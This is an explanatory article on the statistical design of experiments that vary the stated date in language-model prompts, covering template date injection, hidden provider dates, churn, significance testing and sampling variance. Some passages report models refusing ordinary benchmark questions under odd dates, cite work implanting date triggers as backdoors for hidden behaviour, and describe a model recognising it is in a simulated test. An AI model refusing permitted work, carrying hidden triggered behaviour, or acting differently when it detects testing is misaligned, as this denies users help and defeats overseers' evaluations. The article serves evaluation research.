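# Statistical design of date-perturbation experiments on language models

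## What is a date-perturbation experiment?

In a date-perturbation experiment, researchers give a language model the same prompts with different stated dates and compare the answers. The stated date is the date given in the prompt, which may differ from the real date of the run. Researchers usually choose one stated date as the baseline date and compare answers under the other dates with answers under that one. They run these experiments because many models receive a date with every request, often without the user's knowledge, and that date can change answers to questions that have nothing to do with time.

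*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) gives an example from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. The question asks for all zeros of x² + 1 in Z₂. Z₂ is an arithmetic with only two numbers, 0 and 1, in which 1 + 1 = 0, so the correct answer is x = 1. When the prompt gave the date as 10 February 2025, Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, worked out 1² + 1 as 2, concluded that there are no zeros and chose the wrong option. When an otherwise identical prompt gave the date as 12 February 2025, the model worked out the same sum as 0 and chose the right option. The software involved no random choice.

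The change of date therefore caused the change of answer. But the model may do slightly worse at everything when the date is 10 February. It may instead get this question wrong and another right, leaving its total score unchanged. Or a stray comma might have had the same effect as the date. One pair of answers cannot distinguish these possibilities, so designing a date-perturbation experiment mostly means collecting enough of the right comparisons to do so.

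### How a date gets into a prompt

A chat model receives a system prompt before the user's message. This text describes how the model should behave and gives it information about its situation. An application's developer normally writes the system prompt, but other parties can add information to it, such as the date.

With open models, which anyone can download and run, the date usually comes from the chat template, a short piece of code that ships with the model and turns a list of messages into a single text input. *Writing a chat template*, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, describes a function called strftime_now that fetches the current date and time, and notes that system messages often require it. The template runs at every request and uses the clock of the computer it runs on, so the prompt changes at midnight without anyone editing it.

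Users can be surprised to find dates added to their prompts. In the Hugging Face discussion *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, a user of a Llama model supplied a one-line system message and found two more lines above it in the finished prompt. One gave the model's knowledge cutoff as December 2023, and the other gave today's date as 26 July 2024. When the user asked whether Meta intended this, Meta's representative said it did and that the template uses the current date automatically unless the developer overrides it.

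Experimenters have to know how their model receives the date, because this varies from model to model. Of the six templates that Zahran and colleagues studied, five take the date from the system clock. The template of the older Llama-3.1 writes 26 July 2024 unless the serving software passes it another date. IBM's Granite and Mistral's model carry the date in a default system message, so developers who supply their own system message remove it. For its open model, gpt-oss, OpenAI shows developers how to build a system message with a "conversation start date", but the corresponding function in the *harmony_utils* module of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, treats that date as optional. Two laboratories can therefore run the same model on the same day and send it different dates.

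When a model runs on its provider's servers, the provider may supply the date in text that the experimenter never sees. In August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's programming interface (API) and got the right one, though his request contained no date (Willison 2025, *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*). When he added a system prompt that said only to speak French, the model gave the right date in French, so his prompt had not replaced OpenAI's hidden one. OpenAI has since advised developers, in *Using GPT-5.5*, to leave the current date out of their prompts because the model already has it, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

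A prompt may contain a date even when the model's default template does not. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, note that the default template of the open model Qwen3 has no date. When they used Qwen3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, with an empty system prompt and no internet access, it still gave the date as 10 July 2026. They infer that the provider had inserted it. They could not set the date for GPT-5.1, so they ran the same questions on seven successive days in December 2025, as the date supplied by OpenAI's servers changed.

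Consumer apps and programming interfaces (APIs) can also differ, so a result from an app may not carry over to the API. Anthropic's *System prompts* contains the instructions behind its Claude apps, and the Claude Haiku 4.5 prompt there has a placeholder for the current date and time. Anthropic says that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API. As of November 2026, it publishes only one of the prompt versions for current models, the one that some chats use with web search turned off.

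If a system adds a hidden date to the prompt, a model given a different date by the experimenter may see both, and the experiment may end up measuring how the model resolves the conflict. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a forum post from February 2026, a developer instructed several models to behave as though it were 6 February. GPT-5.2 complied, but GPT-5 mini answered 12 February and said it was following a system message that conflicted with the developer's instruction. *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*, an August 2026 post on the same forum, describes a similar conflict caused by a tool. A user in Bogotá stated the local date late on 13 August, and the model repeated it correctly. With OpenAI's web search attached, the model answered 14 August, although it ran no search. The request had grown from 61 tokens (the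 words and word fragments in which a model reads and writes) to 4,497, and the added text included a sentence giving the date in UTC.

### Who records the date

Most benchmark results come from an evaluation stack, a program that gives a model questions and scores its answers. Zahran and colleagues inspected the source code of eleven widely used stacks in August 2026 and found that none pins the date, or fixes it to a constant, by default. Users of lm-evaluation-harness, one of the best-known stacks, can pass in a date by hand. None of the eleven records the prompt's date as a separate field in its results. Three can save the full prompt in detailed logs, but these logs are optional or access-restricted. A fourth, HELM, keeps the full prompt in a cache.

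The time of a run is a poor substitute for a record of the date in the prompt. For one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Zahran and colleagues found a run from 27 September 2024 whose saved prompts gave the date as 26 July 2024, the template's fallback date. OpenAI's simple-evals always gives the date as 1 April 2024 in two of its system prompts, and it cannot detect what a provider's server adds afterwards.

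Zahran and colleagues screened 69 papers from major conferences in 2025 and 2026 whose titles or abstracts named Llama-3.2, SmolLM3 or gpt-oss, and kept the 16 that had run a model with an official template that inserts a date. None of the 16 states the date its prompts contained. Yet 13 name the type of GPU and 10 describe how the software chose the model's words, so general carelessness doesn't explain the omission. For three of the papers, the released code contains a path that fixes the date, but the paper doesn't mention that path.

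The sample of 16 is small and covers only papers that name one of three model families in the title or abstract. Even if one in six such papers reported its date, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The audit therefore supports the claim that reporting is rare, but it cannot show that nobody does it. Either way, the date behind a published score is usually unknown and sometimes can no longer be recovered.

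### Score shifts, churn and date triggers

People vary the date for different purposes, and a design that suits one purpose can be useless for another.

An item is one question or task given to a model under every stated date. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 items correctly under one date and 70 under another, but five items change from right to wrong and five others from wrong to right. The score shift is the change in the average outcome, which is zero here because the gains and losses cancel. The churn is the share of items whose outcome differs, which is 10% here because it counts changes in both directions.

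Score shifts matter to anyone who ranks models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran nine models under every date of 2024 and found that moving the stated date from 26 to 27 June swapped first and second place on MMLU, between Qwen3-Next and the larger gpt-oss model. Swaps were to be expected, because the two models stood only 0.7 percentage points apart with no date in the prompt, and their scores ranged over 2.1 and 3.5 points respectively across the year's dates. But gaps that small are common on leaderboards. Experiments can also measure outcomes other than correctness. Willison (2023) relayed a much-disputed test in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote shorter answers when the system prompt put the date in December. Whatever the outcome, the experimenter needs to average over many items, because the date's effect is small and individual items are noisy.

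Churn matters to people who work with individual answers. Researchers who collect a model's mistakes to study them, and safety teams that store prompts known to break a model's safeguards, need the same prompt to give the same result next week. Zahran and colleagues found churn in every model they tested, with a median of 6.6% between two dates from 2024 to 2026. To measure churn, an experimenter must keep the result for each item under each date, because the total score doesn't show which results changed. The experimenter must also do a second run with the date unchanged, because some systems change their answers even then.

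A date trigger is a stated date or period that switches on a distinct behaviour the task does not call for. Zahran and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers deliberately trained dates into models as triggers for hidden behaviour. Zahran and colleagues implanted no triggers themselves, but their automated search over millions of dates found some that act in a similar way. When the stated date was 1 July 1963, Llama-3.2-3B's response to a request for an essay without commas began with an objection that the date was not valid. The objection contained commas, so the response failed. They also examined 41 items that the model got right under the baseline date and wrong under two such dates in 1963, and counted 25 refusals.

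A comparison of two dates will almost certainly miss a trigger of this kind, however many items it includes. Zahran and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 14 July in about fifty different years between 1 and 9999, and none lowered its MMLU score by more than 5.2 points. The date 17 January 3846 lowered it by 36.5 points. A search for triggers therefore has to test many dates, but it can often use fewer items if the behaviour is striking enough. It should also record the behaviour itself, because scoring answers only as right or wrong counts a refusal as an ordinary mistake and may miss hidden behaviour that leaves the answers correct.

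### When the date ought to matter

A model should often use the date. Someone who asks who holds an office now, or how long remains until a deadline, expects an answer that depends on the day. The developer on OpenAI's forum was testing an agent that reads search results and proposes the next date for an appointment, and it would be a mistake for that agent to ignore the current date. OpenAI tells developers to state a date explicitly when an application needs the user's local date or the date on which a policy takes effect. Because answers to such tasks are supposed to change with the date, a test has to check whether they change correctly.

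If a model's answer changes with the date, the change is suspicious when the correct answer is the same on every date, as it is for the zeros of x² + 1 in Z₂. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried to use only questions of this kind. They had the larger gpt-oss model classify every question in their benchmarks, including 14,042 from MMLU, and it marked none as depending on the current date or time. This is a useful screen, but it relies on the judgement of one language model, which was also among the models tested, so it would be sensible to have a person read the questions whose answers changed.

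Some cases fall between the two. *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* describes one from Andon Labs, a company that tests models in simulated settings. The simulation told GPT-5 mini that the date was 10 August 2026, but the model also had a hidden system date of 17 September 2025. It noticed the conflict and considered asking whether to simulate the later date. Andon Labs worries that a model which recognises a simulation may behave differently in it. Here the date matters to the task only as a clue about whether the task is genuine. The model's inference is reasonable, but it can still ruin the experiment. "Suspicious" therefore means that a change needs an explanation, which may be innocent.

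### Decoding and the statistics of chance

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software chooses one. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token. Sampling chooses a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, if the only two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, these become 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5, and 55% and 45% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most probable token approaches 100%, so sampling becomes equivalent to greedy decoding.

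Zahran and colleagues used greedy decoding, so they could attribute the changed algebra answer to the date. Greedy decoding is not always available. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever the model's reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning cannot be turned off. Such a model can give different answers to an identical prompt, so a difference between the answers for two dates may not be caused by the date.

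Token sampling and the choice of questions are both sources of chance, and greedy decoding removes only the first. In one of Zahran and colleagues' smaller results, IBM's Granite-3.3-8B solved 84 of 96 grade-school mathematics problems under its baseline date, 14 July 2026. It solved 81 under "February 31, 8870", an impossible date that their search had produced. Four answers changed from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. A rerun would give the same counts, but nobody knows whether another 96 problems of the same kind would also show a loss.

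The measured loss is 3/96, or 3.1 percentage points. Its **standard error** is the typical distance between such a measurement and the value that an unlimited supply of similar problems would give. It follows from the counts. Give each problem +1 if the new date lost it, −1 if the new date gained it and 0 if nothing changed. The mean is 3/96, and the standard deviation is

√(5/96 − (3/96)²) ≈ 0.226.

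Dividing by √96 gives a standard error of about 0.023, or 2.3 points.

A **confidence interval** turns this into a range. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. Here the interval runs from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 7.6, though the formula is rough with only five changed problems. The data are compatible with no effect and also with a loss that most evaluators would care about.

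The **p-value** is the probability of getting a result at least this lopsided by chance if the date had no tendency to help or harm. Without such a tendency, each of the five changed problems is like a coin toss. Five tosses have 32 equally likely outcomes, and 12 of them split four to one or five to nil, in either direction. So p = 12/32 = 0.375, which matches the figure Zahran and colleagues report. This is not the probability that the date is harmless, because the calculation assumes from the start that it is.

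Many researchers report an effect when p falls below 0.05. If there is no effect, a researcher who runs a single test will then report one at most 5% of the time. That error is a **false positive**. The opposite error, a **false negative**, is to miss an effect that exists. The Granite comparison had a high risk of a false negative because only five answers changed. Even the most extreme result, with all five going from right to wrong (a loss of 5.2 points), would have given a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the threshold.

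By contrast, when Llama-3.2-3B was tested on 96 MMLU items under the date 25 February 1941, it missed 19 that it had answered correctly under the baseline date and gained one. The same coin-toss reasoning gives a p-value of 42/1,048,576, or about 0.00004. The confidence interval, calculated the same way as before, runs from a loss of 10 percentage points to a loss of 27, so the size of the loss is still uncertain by a factor of more than two.

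## How should two prompts that differ only in date be built?

A p-value of 0.00004 makes chance an unlikely explanation for the answers that Llama-3.2-3B lost under the 1941 date. But the p-value can't separate the effect of the date from the effect of any other difference between the two sets of prompts, so the experimenter has to build prompts that differ only in date.

### One template, one date field

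The simplest method is to write one template with an empty date field and have a program fill it in, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did. For multiple-choice questions, their system prompt contained only the words "Current date:" and the date, and the rest of the prompt held the question and its four options. Because the prompts for 26 June and 27 June came from the same template, they could not differ by a stray space or line break.

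A custom template gives every model the same wording, but it may differ from what a model receives in ordinary use. Zahran and colleagues kept each model's official template and set the date inside it. Llama's template has a `date_string` parameter for this. If a template has no such parameter, the experimenter can replace the finished system prompt or edit the template. Official templates are better for learning how deployed models behave, and a shared custom template is better for comparing models.

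Both prompts in a pair should use the same date format. Llama's template uses 14 Jul 2026, Granite's uses July 14, 2026, and Mistral's uses only digits, with the year first. Switching between these formats changes the prompt in a second way, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note that the effect of changing the format remains unexplored.

The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens. Llama uses one token for the day, one for the month and two for the year, whereas Granite uses one token for each digit of the day and year. For Granite, "July 9" is therefore one token shorter than "July 14", and every token after the date shifts one position earlier. Writing the day as 09 avoids this. Zahran and colleagues compared consecutive days using pairs such as 10 and 11 February 2025, whose prompts differ in exactly one token. Going from 09 to 10 February would have changed two digits.

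The experimenter also has to decide which part of the date to vary. Zahran and colleagues ranked all 1,096 days from 2024 to 2026 by how far each shifted a model's output probabilities. The month explained 41% to 63% of the variation for the two Llama models, while the year explained 83% to 95% for Mistral. Two prompts that differ only in the day may miss such effects. If the day, month and year all change at once, the experimenter can't tell which of them mattered.

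Every stated date should exist. A program that combines any day from 1 to 31 with any month will produce 20 impossible dates for 2024 to 2026, such as 30 February. Zahran and colleagues dropped these from the ranking. If they had kept them, impossible dates would have taken at least the top six places for Granite on all four benchmarks, and the experiment would have measured how Granite reacts to dates that don't exist. If the prompt also gives a weekday, the weekday has to match the date.

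The last step is to save the prompts after the template has run and compare them token by token, because settings alone don't reliably show what a prompt contains. One of the 16 papers that Zahran and colleagues audited pinned an old version of Hugging Face's Transformers library, which lacks the function that reads the clock, so its Llama-3.2 prompts fell back to 26 July 2024. In some of Zahran and colleagues' own fine-tuning runs, Granite's baseline date came out in a different form from the one its template produces, and they had to leave those runs out.

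### The order of the calls

A hosted model can change while an experiment is running. If the experimenter sends all the January prompts on Monday and all the December prompts on Tuesday, an overnight change to the service will look like an effect of the stated date.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They found no overall drift, but cycles lasting from about nine hours to a week accounted for about 20% of the variance and together moved the average score by up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suspect that providers use cheaper ways of running a model when demand is high.

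The evidence for a daily rhythm is weaker than it appears from these figures. The researchers found no distinct peak at 24 hours, and one of the peaks they did find was at 30.9 hours, where their theory predicted 28. A swing on one physics task also may not carry over to an average over thousands of questions. But the two leading models' MMLU scores varied by only 2.1 to 3.5 points across a whole year of stated dates, so a daily swing much smaller than 14 points could still matter.

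Providers also make lasting changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. They sent each endpoint a very short prompt every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. In just over four months they detected 37 likely changes. Their method can detect a single step of further training, so some of these changes may have been too small to affect answers. One provider, Fireworks, had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, a rate that gives a two-week experiment on one endpoint about one chance in twelve of including a change.

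The experimenter can send each item under all its stated dates within a few moments, in random order, before moving to the next. Both prompts in a pair then run under nearly the same service conditions, and neither date always goes first, so changes in the service still add noise but no longer favour one date. Logging the real time of every call also helps. If the provider inserts the real date, the experimenter should try to finish within one UTC day so that the hidden date stays the same.

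Researchers can't mix the order of dates when only the provider can set the date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore had to take the dates in calendar order in their week-long test of GPT-5.1. They ran every test twice each day and got identical scores both times. This is good evidence against random variation within a day, but it doesn't rule out changes to the service between days. Their results for open models, whose dates they set themselves, are stronger evidence that the date has an effect.

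Someone who runs an open model on their own machine has less reason to worry about the time of day, but the model's answer can still depend on which other prompts the computer processes in the same batch. When Zahran and colleagues tested whether models refuse harmless requests, they grouped the prompts into batches the same way for every date.

### A second date in the prompt

A carefully matched pair of prompts can still fail if the provider adds its own date. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* reports one answer each from GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models. Only GPT-5 mini gave a hidden date instead of the one in the developer's instruction. All four reported high confidence, so confidence doesn't help in spotting the problem. One answer per model is enough to show that a hidden date can override a stated one, but it is little evidence of how often each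 model would follow the instruction.

If the hidden date is 12 February and the experimenter compares stated dates of 12 February and 6 February, the first prompt is consistent and the second contradicts itself. Any difference in the answers may then come from the contradiction rather than the change of date. Using two stated dates that both differ from the hidden one removes this imbalance, although the model may then ignore both. Running an open model directly avoids the problem.

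The experimenter can check for a hidden date by asking the model for the current date in a prompt that contains no date, as Willison did with GPT-5. This check should use the same tools and settings as the experiment, and it may need repeating at different hours. *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context* describes a conflict that arises for only part of the day. For a user five hours behind UTC, the tool's date is one day ahead of the local date from 7 p.m. to midnight, so a check at noon would miss the conflict.

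### Repeating the date without using it

A model that can repeat the stated date may make little other use of it. To study this, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used two methods to measure which year a model treats as current. They asked the model directly, and they inferred the year from its verb tenses. Someone writing in 2026 would continue "In 1960 there" with "was", and "In 2040 there" with "will". The researchers tried successive years in this phrase and took the model's implied current year to be the first at which it gave present and future verbs a higher probability than past ones.

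They next trained OLMo2-1B, a small open model, further with a system prompt that gave the current year as 2023. They then prompted it with each year from 1900 to 2250 as the current year, 351 target years in all. When asked, the model stated the new year correctly in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verbs matched in only 1.7%. Without a year in the system prompt during that training, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. The implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, regardless of the year in the prompt.

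Larger models can show the same gap. Qwen3.5-9B stated the prompted year correctly every time, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.1% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B had the best verb-tense result among the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 models, at 53.3%.

This test is severe because it requires an exact match and most of the target years are far from any plausible date, so the results don't show that changing 2025 to 2026 has no effect on a model. Verb tense is also only one behaviour, and a date can change a model's answers to algebra questions without changing its grammar. But the gap shows that asking a model for the date is too weak a check. If an experimenter runs only that check and finds no date effect, the behaviour under study may not depend on the date, or the model may have barely used the date. Questions that can be answered only by using the date help distinguish these two explanations.

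### Clashes with the knowledge cutoff

Many templates also print the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data supposedly ends. In Llama's template, the line "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" appears directly above today's date. Setting today's date to 1941 therefore implies that the model's knowledge extends more than 80 years into the future.

Zahran and colleagues tested whether this clash explains Llama-3.2-3B's losses. They edited the cutoff line and reran the model under two damaging dates that their search had found. They used 25 February 1941 with MMLU and 28 September 1963 with IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as "use no commas".

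| Cutoff line | Loss on MMLU, 1941 date (points) | Loss on IFEval, 1963 date (points) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, as supplied | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| Changed to 1900 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Changed to 3000 | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| Deleted | 7.3 | 3.1 |

When the cutoff was 1900, both stated dates came after it and most of the loss disappeared, so the cutoff line clearly matters. But a cutoff in the year 3000 also removed 61% of the loss on MMLU and 40% on IFEval, when it should have removed none if the model were reacting only to a date before its cutoff. That result is hard to interpret because a cutoff in 3000 is itself strange. Each figure is also based on 96 items, so the gap between 3.1 and 5.2 points is a difference of only two items.

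A date earlier than the cutoff printed in the template doesn't harm every model. The templates of the four models from other families also print a cutoff, and Zahran and colleagues gave those models earlier dates, but none of them lost accuracy on the benchmarks through refusals.

Refusals were the most common failure for Llama-3.2-3B. Zahran and colleagues examined 41 of its newly wrong answers on MMLU and IFEval under two other dates from 1963. Of these, 61% were refusals, 24% were ordinary wrong answers, and 15% broke one of the rules with an opening remark, like the essay that was meant to have no commas. Only 6 of the 25 refusals mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff. Most were generic, such as "I can't help with that", so a search for complaints about the date would have missed them.

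On MMLU, 11 of the 18 newly wrong responses contained no answer letter, but the scoring program counted them as ordinary mistakes. Zahran and colleagues also scored the model by the probability it gave to each answer letter, without having it write a response. The loss under the 1941 date fell from 18.8 points to 5.2, although this method also gave lower accuracy under the baseline date. The model seems to have kept most of its knowledge but declined to use it.

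Two plausible dates can also fall on opposite sides of a model's cutoff. SmolLM3's template gives its cutoff as June 2025, which lies between 10 February and 25 November 2025, two of the dates that Zahran and colleagues used. The crossing probably mattered little, because SmolLM3's churn was 15.9% between plausible dates in general and 16.0% between consecutive days, and none of the consecutive pairs crossed the cutoff. Still, it is easy to choose two dates on the same side.

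With a hosted model, the cutoff line may be hidden, and it may be wrong. *TO OPENAI*, a forum post about GPT-5, reproduces a hidden message with a cutoff of October 2024 directly above the current date. In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, users report that GPT-5.4 gives its cutoff as June 2024, though one user obtained news from as late as June 2025 without web search. Users got these details from the models, so the exact wording is uncertain. An experimenter can at least ask the model for its cutoff and record the answer along with the hidden date.

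### Questions whose answers depend on the date

The main comparison should exclude items whose correct answer changes with the date. Some of these are obvious, such as questions about someone's age or the number of days left in the year, but questions about current law, sporting records or the recommended treatment for a disease are easier to miss. Items that specify their own date, with a phrase like "as of 2019", can usually be included.

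The language model that screened Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' benchmarks flagged none of almost 29,000 items as depending on the date. That may be correct, but it doesn't show that the model can detect such items. The experimenter can test this by adding, say, fifty questions that certainly depend on the date and counting how many the model flags.

It also helps to work out each item's correct answer under the earliest and latest stated dates in the experiment and check whether they differ, which is more specific than asking whether the answer "depends on time". The result depends on the range of dates. For example, a question about the number of planets is safe for 2024 to 2026, but not for an experiment that includes 1941, when astronomers counted Pluto as a planet. The people who review the flagged items and the items with changed answers should not know which date produced which answer,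 because they might otherwise drop items that undermine a result.

A separate set of time-dependent items can check that the manipulation worked. The best items have answers that follow from the stated date alone, such as the number of days until 1 March or whether a ticket with a given expiry date is still valid. Answers that follow a hidden date instead show that it conflicts with the stated one. If the answers follow neither date, the model may be ignoring the date or may be bad at arithmetic. The experimenter can find out which by putting the date in the question itself. A model that succeeds only then can do the arithmetic but did not use the date in the system prompt.

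Whether the date should matter can also depend on the instructions. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) studied economic forecasts to find out whether researchers can fairly test a language model on past events. Forecasts should normally depend on the date, because a forecaster in 2008 knows things about 2008 that the statistics in the prompt leave out. But researchers running these tests often tell the model to ignore everything it knows about the period after a certain date. If it obeys, its forecast should rest on the statistics in the prompt and on general economic knowledge from before that date.

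In one of their pairs, both prompts tell the model to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002, apart from the statistics supplied. Both give an interest rate of 3.0%, economic growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%, and ask for the interest rate a year later. The first prompt gives today's date as 15 May 2005, when these were the real figures, and the second gives it as 15 February 2030. A model passes if its forecasts do not change with the date.

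Eliseev and Seleznev built such pairs for 80 quarterly dates and three economic variables, and collected 100 forecasts per prompt at a temperature of 0.7. All three models they tested, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed. Given the statistics for November 2008, the models forecast lower interest rates, inflation and growth under the real date than under the 2030 date. They mostly interpreted the figures as the start of a recession under the real date, and gave more weight to the risk of inflation under the fake one. The real date had revealed which period the figures came from. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations often contained no sign of this, so an experimenter who read only the explanations for the real date could have missed it.

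These results show that a date can strongly affect a model's reasoning when the date carries information about the task, even though a prompted year barely changes verb tense. Eliseev and Seleznev acknowledge that the results don't prove the models used forbidden knowledge, because a model might react to the date for some other reason.

Eliseev and Seleznev always set the fake date in February, while the real dates fell in four different months. This could have affected their comparison, because some of Qwen3 Instruct's growth forecasts varied with the season. They repeated the comparison with the same month in both prompts, and large differences remained. Their prompts also mention several dates, including the quarter that the statistics describe and the day of the forecast, and all of these had to move together to keep each prompt consistent.

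### An example pair and its checks

For example, these are the relevant parts of the two Llama-3.2-3B prompts for the question about the zeros of x² + 1 in Z₂.

| Part of the prompt | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff line | Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023 | Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023 |
| Date line | Today Date: 10 Feb 2025 | Today Date: 12 Feb 2025 |
| Question | Find all zeros of x² + 1 in Z₂ (four options) | Find all zeros of x² + 1 in Z₂ (four options) |

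An experimenter could check the pair as follows.

1. Save both finished prompts and compare them token by token. Llama reads the day as one token, so exactly one token should differ.
2. Confirm that both dates exist and fall on the same side of the cutoff. Here both come after December 2023.
3. Look for a second date. When an open model runs on the experimenter's own machine, the saved prompt is everything the model receives, so reading it is enough. With a hosted model, remove the date line and ask for the current date.
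4. Work out the correct answer under each date. It is x = 1 under both.
5. Replace the algebra question with "What is today's date?" and then with "How many days are there until 1 March 2025?" The correct answers to the second question are 19 under prompt A and 17 under prompt B.
6. Run both prompts with the same batch composition. On a hosted service, send them one after the other in random order and log the time.
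7. Keep the full responses and mark refusals separately from wrong answers.

Suppose the model fails the date check by answering "19 days" under both dates. The change in its algebra answer would still be a valid finding, because the date can affect a calculation without the model using it as a date. But if the algebra answer had stayed the same, it would be unclear whether the model had registered the new date at all.

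## How much do answers vary when the date does not change?

Two prompts that differ only in date may get different answers for reasons unrelated to the date, so the experimenter has to measure this variation before attributing any difference to the date.

### Sampling variance

When the software samples tokens, the model has some probability of answering each item correctly. Suppose it answers an item correctly 70% of the time under the baseline date. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the variance of the score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. This is the item's **sampling variance**. It is zero for an item the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and it peaks at 0.25 for an item the model gets right half the time. Other outcomes, such as answer length, also have a sampling variance, which is their variance among repeated answers to one prompt.

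Suppose an experimenter collects one answer to this question under each of two dates. If the date has no effect, the two outcomes differ with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. If the second date raises the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 80%, they differ with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 38%. A ten-point improvement would make the outcomes differ slightly less often, so one answer per date can't distinguish a date effect from ordinary variation between reruns. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, make the same objection to any experiment that compares one answer from before a prompt edit with one from after it.

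Averaging over many items reduces noise but can still leave a lot of it. With 500 items and an average sampling variance of 0.10, the difference in score between two runs under the same date has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.10/500), or 2 percentage points. A model would have that variance if it in effect tossed a coin on 40% of the items and never varied on the rest. About one in twenty such pairs of runs would differ by more than 3.9 points.

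A lower temperature reduces sampling variance, but it also changes what the experiment measures. For example, a model that picks the correct token 60% of the time at temperature 1 will pick it every time at temperature 0. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that averaging repeated answers leaves the expected score unchanged, whereas lowering the temperature or taking a majority vote does not. An experimenter who wants to learn how a deployed application responds to the date should therefore keep the application's temperature and average repeated answers to reduce the noise.

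### More answers or more items?

Suppose the experimenter draws K independent answers per item under each date, averages them, subtracts one date's average from the other's, and then averages these differences over n items. The variance of the result is

(V_d + 2V_s/K) / n.

V_s is the average sampling variance within an item. Averaging K answers divides it by K, and the factor of 2 is there because both dates contribute noise. V_d is the variance across items of the true date effect, which is the change in an item's probability of a correct answer when the date changes. Repeating the same items can't reduce V_d because it reflects the choice of items, and another 500 might have included more that are sensitive to the date.

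The table below assumes that V_s is 0.10 and V_d is 0.005. With that V_d, the date typically raises or lowers an item's probability of a correct answer by about 7 percentage points.

| Items | Answers per item and date | Total answers, both dates | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.7 |
| 500 | 40 | 40,000 | 0.4 |
| 500 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.3 |
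| 5,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.6 |

For the same total of 10,000 answers, new items give a slightly more precise estimate than repeated ones. Under this formula they can never give a less precise one, because new items shrink both terms while repeats shrink only 2V_s/K. But benchmarks have a limited number of items and good new ones take work to write, so repeats are often more practical. Repeats remain worthwhile until 2V_s/K falls to about the size of V_d, which happens here at K = 40. A power calculation then determines how many items the experiment needs.

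Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, ran into the same limit when they compared rules for discarding unlikely tokens before sampling. They calculate that resolving a one-point difference between two such rules takes 8 to 32 answers per prompt on three larger benchmarks and about 210 on AIME 2025, a 30-problem mathematics competition. The AIME figure depends on their estimate of how much the difference varies between problems, and at the upper end of that estimate's confidence interval, no number of answers would be enough.

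Counting repeated answers to an item as extra items can make the standard error too small. With 500 items and K = 100, an analysis that treated all 50,000 pairs of answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.20 points, when the true value is 0.37. The experimenter can avoid this mistake by taking the difference between each item's two averages and calculating the standard error from the spread of those 500 differences. That spread includes both sources of variance.

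V_d drops out of the standard error if the 500 items are the only ones of interest, as they may be for a safety team with a fixed collection of stored prompts. The standard error then shrinks towards zero as K grows, but the conclusion applies only to those items. Wang compares this case to a driving test whose questions are published in advance, and argues that most evaluations are meant to measure an ability beyond answering their particular questions.

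### Wang's measurements

For more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang measured the variation between answers to one question, which he calls prediction noise, and the variation from the choice of questions, which he calls data noise. When two models each answer the same questions once, the prediction noise variance corresponds to 2V_s and the data noise variance to V_d.

Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. Each model answered each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500 about 1,000 times, and the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. In one comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, the ratio of the two standard errors was about one-sixth, similar to the 1 to 6.3 given by the values assumed in the table above. At that ratio, averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total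 standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer per task.

Wang also works through an example for HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. If two models answer different sets of problems, with one answer per problem, their scores must differ by about 11 points for p to fall below 0.05. Giving both models the same problems lowers the required difference to about 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

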